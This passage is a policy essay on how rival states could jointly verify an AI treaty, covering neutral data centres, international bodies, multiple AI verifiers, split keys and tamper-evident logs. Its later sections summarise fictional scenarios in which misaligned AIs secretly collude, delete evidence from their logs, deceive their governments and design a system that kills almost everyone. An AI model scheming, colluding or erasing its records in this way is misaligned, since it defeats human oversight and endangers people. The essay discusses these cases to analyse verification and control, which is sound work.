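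Argentina and Brazil have gone further in running inspections together. Both had secretive nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. Since 1991 a joint agency, ABACC, has sent each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. Each country therefore learns about the other's plants through inspectors it nominated, who work for the joint agency. But the two presidents had already begun visiting each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, so ABACC is better evidence that a joint inspectorate can preserve trust than that it can create it.

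In the March case, joint construction would make the finding harder for B to dismiss. If B's engineers had approved every stage of the AI's training, B could not easily claim that A had rigged it. If the AI cleared B, however, A would have to consider whether one of those engineers had hidden something in it. If both states had to approve each inquiry, B could block one by refusing, so the agreement would need to let either state open an inquiry alone, perhaps with a yearly limit to prevent harassment.

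### A neutral place to run it

After Crypto AG, neither state would have much reason to trust an AI just because a Swiss company had built it. A neutral country might be more useful as a landlord. Harack proposes a data centre in a neutral country, or under an international institution, that both states would help to build, inspect and monitor. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. In the March case it would work like this:

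1. Throughout March, devices on the network in B's own data centre make cryptographic fingerprints of the data passing between its computers and send them to A.
2. When A complains, B sends the underlying records to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. Machines there check that the records match the fingerprints.
4. The machines run A's tests on the records. A cannot see the records, and B cannot see the contents of the tests.
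5. Both states receive the result, and the centre deletes the records.

If B left the secret training run out of its records, some of the fingerprints would have no matching data. But the scheme would not detect a run on computers outside the monitored network.

The host country would gain little power from the centre because it could not read either side's data. It could threaten to close the centre, but Harack notes that having centres in several countries would weaken that threat. It could also seize the centre by force, which no contract can rule out.

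Work on such a centre could begin now, but it would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. Cutting it off from outside networks would make leaks less likely, but the two states would then have trouble monitoring it remotely, because a monitoring signal could also carry data out. Harack regards the feasibility of these centres as one of the main uncertainties in AI verification. Without such a centre, the tests would have to take place on one state's own territory.

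A needs to keep its tests secret so that B cannot prepare for them, but A could also use secret tests to spy on B. In one of Harack's examples, a state tests whether its rival's military AI can recognise a certain camouflage pattern. The answer has nothing to do with the treaty, but the state could use it to hide its tanks. B would therefore want to check A's tests, A would want to check B's checking program, and so on.

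Harack offers only partial remedies. Experts from neutral countries could see more of the tests than either rival would show the other. The centre could replace random parts of A's test with public versions that are supposed to do the same job, and look for a suspicious change in the results. A could also lock in its test with a fingerprint before B reveals how it will check the test. A would then have to either risk exposure or refuse the check, which would be embarrassing. But each such check works only once, because A can prepare for it the next time.

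Restricting the system's output to yes-or-no answers would limit the damage from a dishonest test. If the questions are agreed in advance and B receives every answer that A does, a camouflage test disguised as a training test could reveal only one bit of information, though B would still have to worry about what that bit meant.

### An international body

An international body could act without the accused state's agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors has reported Iran to the UN Security Council over its objections. Such a body could open the March inquiry when A presented its evidence. Other states would give more weight to a finding from a body with 100 members than to one from A's own AI.

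The body would have to decide whether to send its own AI into B's data centres or only check that B's national regulator was enforcing the rules. Harack expects inspecting states to prefer direct inspection, which gives them better information, and host states to prefer checks on the regulator, which protect their secrets. In the March case, relying on the regulator would mean asking it whether B had cheated, and A would be unlikely to accept the answer. Harack takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable.

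States would also dispute the voting rules. INTELSAT, a satellite communications consortium founded in 1964, gave members votes in proportion to their investment, which depended on how much they expected to use the system. The United States began with more than half of the votes, which made the consortium attractive to the leading power, but the Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. China could likewise refuse to join a verification agency that based voting shares on computing power. If each country had one vote instead, the United States might stay out.

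The American government already has little enthusiasm for international bodies that would oversee AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that, as the United States dismisses global governance of AI, China's influence in international organisations will grow, although those organisations may matter less. An American government could then reject an agency's finding as the product of Chinese influence. Enforcement would also be difficult, because both countries can veto UN Security Council action. An international body seems more promising for an agreement among many states than for a dispute between the United States and China.

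### Comparing several systems

The fifth arrangement tries to combine the others. A, B and a third party each provide a system, all three systems examine the same evidence, and any mismatch alerts everyone. Harack suggests this for the devices that fingerprint network traffic, where any mismatch is a clear warning. But AI models that interpret evidence will sometimes give different answers even when nobody has tampered with them, so the states also need a rule for combining those answers.

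Suppose three AI systems each miss 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 4 per cent of innocent sites, and their errors are independent. If a flag from any one system is enough, the group misses 0.1 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 11.5 per cent of innocent sites. If at least two must flag a site, the group misses 2.8 per cent of violations and wrongly flags about 0.5 per cent of innocent sites. The states could use the first rule to decide when to inspect a site and the second to decide when to report a violation.

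These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If all three AIs are adapted from one base model, they may share its weaknesses. Suppose the base model cannot recognise a type of hidden training that accounts for 8 per cent of violations. Each AI still misses 10 per cent of all violations, but the two-out-of-three rule misses about 8.1 per cent instead of 2.8. The group loses about three-quarters of its advantage over a single AI in catching violations, although it still makes fewer false accusations. A host that knew about the weakness could use that type of training every time, and the group would never catch it.

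AI systems built in different countries would not necessarily be independent of each other. Developers everywhere train on much of the same public text, and some also train on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation that can pass on the model's mistakes. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to help companies prevent rivals from distilling their models. Copying a stolen model could also pass on its mistakes. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario related to *AI 2027*, China's leading AI starts as an adapted copy of a stolen American one.

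The states could measure how often two systems make the same errors. If each system gets 100 of 1,000 practice cases wrong and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 10 of the same cases. Some extra overlap is normal because some cases are hard for any system, but if both systems got the same 80 cases wrong, the second would add little. Using different methods would help more than using different brands. One system could be a language model, another a short program that adds up chip records, and a third a team of human analysts. Different methods would not help if all three relied on the same forged archive, so at least one should use evidence that B does not control, such as the satellite images.

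In the same scenario, the American government orders two rival companies' AIs to examine each other for hidden goals, and isolates the copies from their wider networks to prevent collusion. One of the AIs is hostile, but it has already deleted the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in the other's behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. Chinese scientists then ask their own AI to help interpret the published report, not knowing that it has allied with the hostile one. The story illustrates a real weakness in comparing systems, because somebody has to interpret the disagreement and may rely on another AI to do it. It isn't evidence that AIs will behave like this.

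For the March case, the most defensible arrangement seems to be a mixture, in which A and B each bring their own AI to a centre that both have inspected and run it on records that B fingerprinted at the time. Either AI's finding could trigger a visit to the site, but neither would be enough on its own to find B guilty. Each state would then risk little from a flaw in its rival's system. B would still have to trust the centre with its secrets, which is a lot to ask, but a shared AI would require the same.

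### When the AIs design the verifier

Both endings of *AI 2027* describe an extreme form of joint construction. American and Chinese AIs have become far more capable than people and advise their governments on everything. They propose to end the arms race by designing a new AI together, Consensus-1, along with chips that will run nothing else. Both countries will replace their existing systems with it, under international monitoring. In theory neither country has to trust the other, because once most of a country's chips run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would have to overcome the AI running on its own infrastructure.

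In one ending, both national AIs are secretly misaligned. Consensus-1 serves the AIs' goals instead of those of the United States and China, and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the American AI is loyal and the Chinese one is misaligned. The two AIs agree on a public treaty and a secret one. The American AI tells the White House about both, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the public one. Consensus-1 enforces the secret treaty, and China's government later falls.

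As an argument against shared AI, the story depends on three premises:

- At least one of the designers has goals that its government cannot detect.
- People cannot check the design well enough to notice what it will really do.
- The finished system controls so much that nobody can correct the mistake.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because a dishonest designer, human or AI, has to get its plan past whoever reviews it, and in the story nobody can review it. According to the scenario, governments could use such a system for elaborate, verifiable treaties once they had learned how to align very capable AIs. In neither ending have both sides done this. The second ending also shows that a state needs more than a loyal AI of its own. The American AI does what its government wants and still helps deceive China, much as Crypto AG's American owners deceived its customers.

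Putting people in charge of building the system would prevent two AIs from negotiating terms without their governments' knowledge, but only if the people did the work themselves. If engineers let AI write most of the code and accepted tests designed by the same AI, they would have little real control. Even a careful human team could not interpret the finished weights, and one of its members could plant a backdoor for a government. Human-led construction therefore weakens the second premise but does not remove it.

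The third premise is much easier to avoid. Consensus-1 runs the factories and armies of both countries, whereas a verifier needs only to read records and return a few fixed answers. If it gave a false answer about the March case, A might miss a violation, though A's satellites and spies might still find it. The states can protect themselves by giving the verifier no power to enforce its findings, whoever builds it.

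### Control after construction

Two states that built an honest verifier would still have to keep it honest for years. They would first have to decide who holds the model's weights. If each state has a copy, the state being inspected can test forged archives on its copy before submitting them. If only one state has a copy, the other has to depend on its rival. They could instead keep the weights encrypted and divide the key, so that no single party can use them alone.

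Harack warns that requiring every keyholder's consent gives each one a veto, and that destroying any one key would stop the system. It would be safer to split a key into parts and require only some of them. For example, A and B could each hold two of five parts, and a neutral keeper could hold the fifth. If any three parts can start the agreed version, A and the keeper can open the March inquiry without B. If changing the model takes four, neither state can change it without the other. The parts should be combined only inside the sealed machine, because anyone who assembled the full key elsewhere could decrypt and copy the weights.

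Updates also create opportunities to cheat. A state that had found a flaw could veto the repair and keep exploiting it. A state could also hide a backdoor in an urgent repair, when its rival had little time to inspect it. So the two states might agree to keep the old version running until both approve a new one, and to repeat the original tests for every update, however small. But the verifier would then fall behind the AI that hosts could use to deceive it. An expiry date would force the states to renew the verifier, but it would also let either state end the arrangement by doing nothing.

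The logs should record every file the AI read, every answer it gave and every use of a key. Each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting or altering an entry leaves a mismatch. If both states receive the latest fingerprint each day, neither can later rewrite the entries it covers without the other being able to detect it. The contents can stay encrypted in the centre until there is a dispute.

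If B appeals against a finding, another AI could repeat the analysis, but it might share the first one's flaws. Harack considers sending in people as a last resort. Human assessors would enter the neutral centre, examine the evidence that B agreed to show them, and send out a single bit meaning "compliant" or "not compliant", perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Since nobody can erase the assessors' memories, Harack imagines them living in isolation for years after the most sensitive cases, but admits that this would usually be unworkable. For most appeals, a ban on later work for governments or AI companies might be enough.

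Both states would also want an emergency switch. Harack suggests that each might keep the right to wipe or even destroy the centre's memory without the other's consent, in case someone attacked the building to steal the data. B could abuse this right by wiping the memory just before an unfavourable finding. A would still hold the fingerprints, so the inquiry would only be delayed if the agreement required B to resubmit the same records within a set time and treated failure to do so as a violation.

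Any treaty also has to allow for withdrawal. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. A state that stopped using a shared verifier would still know in detail how the system worked and what it tended to miss, so the remaining members might have to replace the system. All members would also need to agree in advance on who deletes the weights and what happens to the sealed logs.

The states can choose how much each would lose by leaving. Harack describes an arrangement in which each places some of its ordinary AI computing in neutral data centres and loses access to it if it leaves. A stronger version would give each state control over licences that the other's chips need to run. Either could then disable part of its rival's AI industry, which resembles the mutual vulnerability of nuclear deterrence. Few governments would accept that at the start, so the two states could begin with a small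 share of their computing and increase it in equal steps. Each would then learn how the other behaved before it had much to lose.
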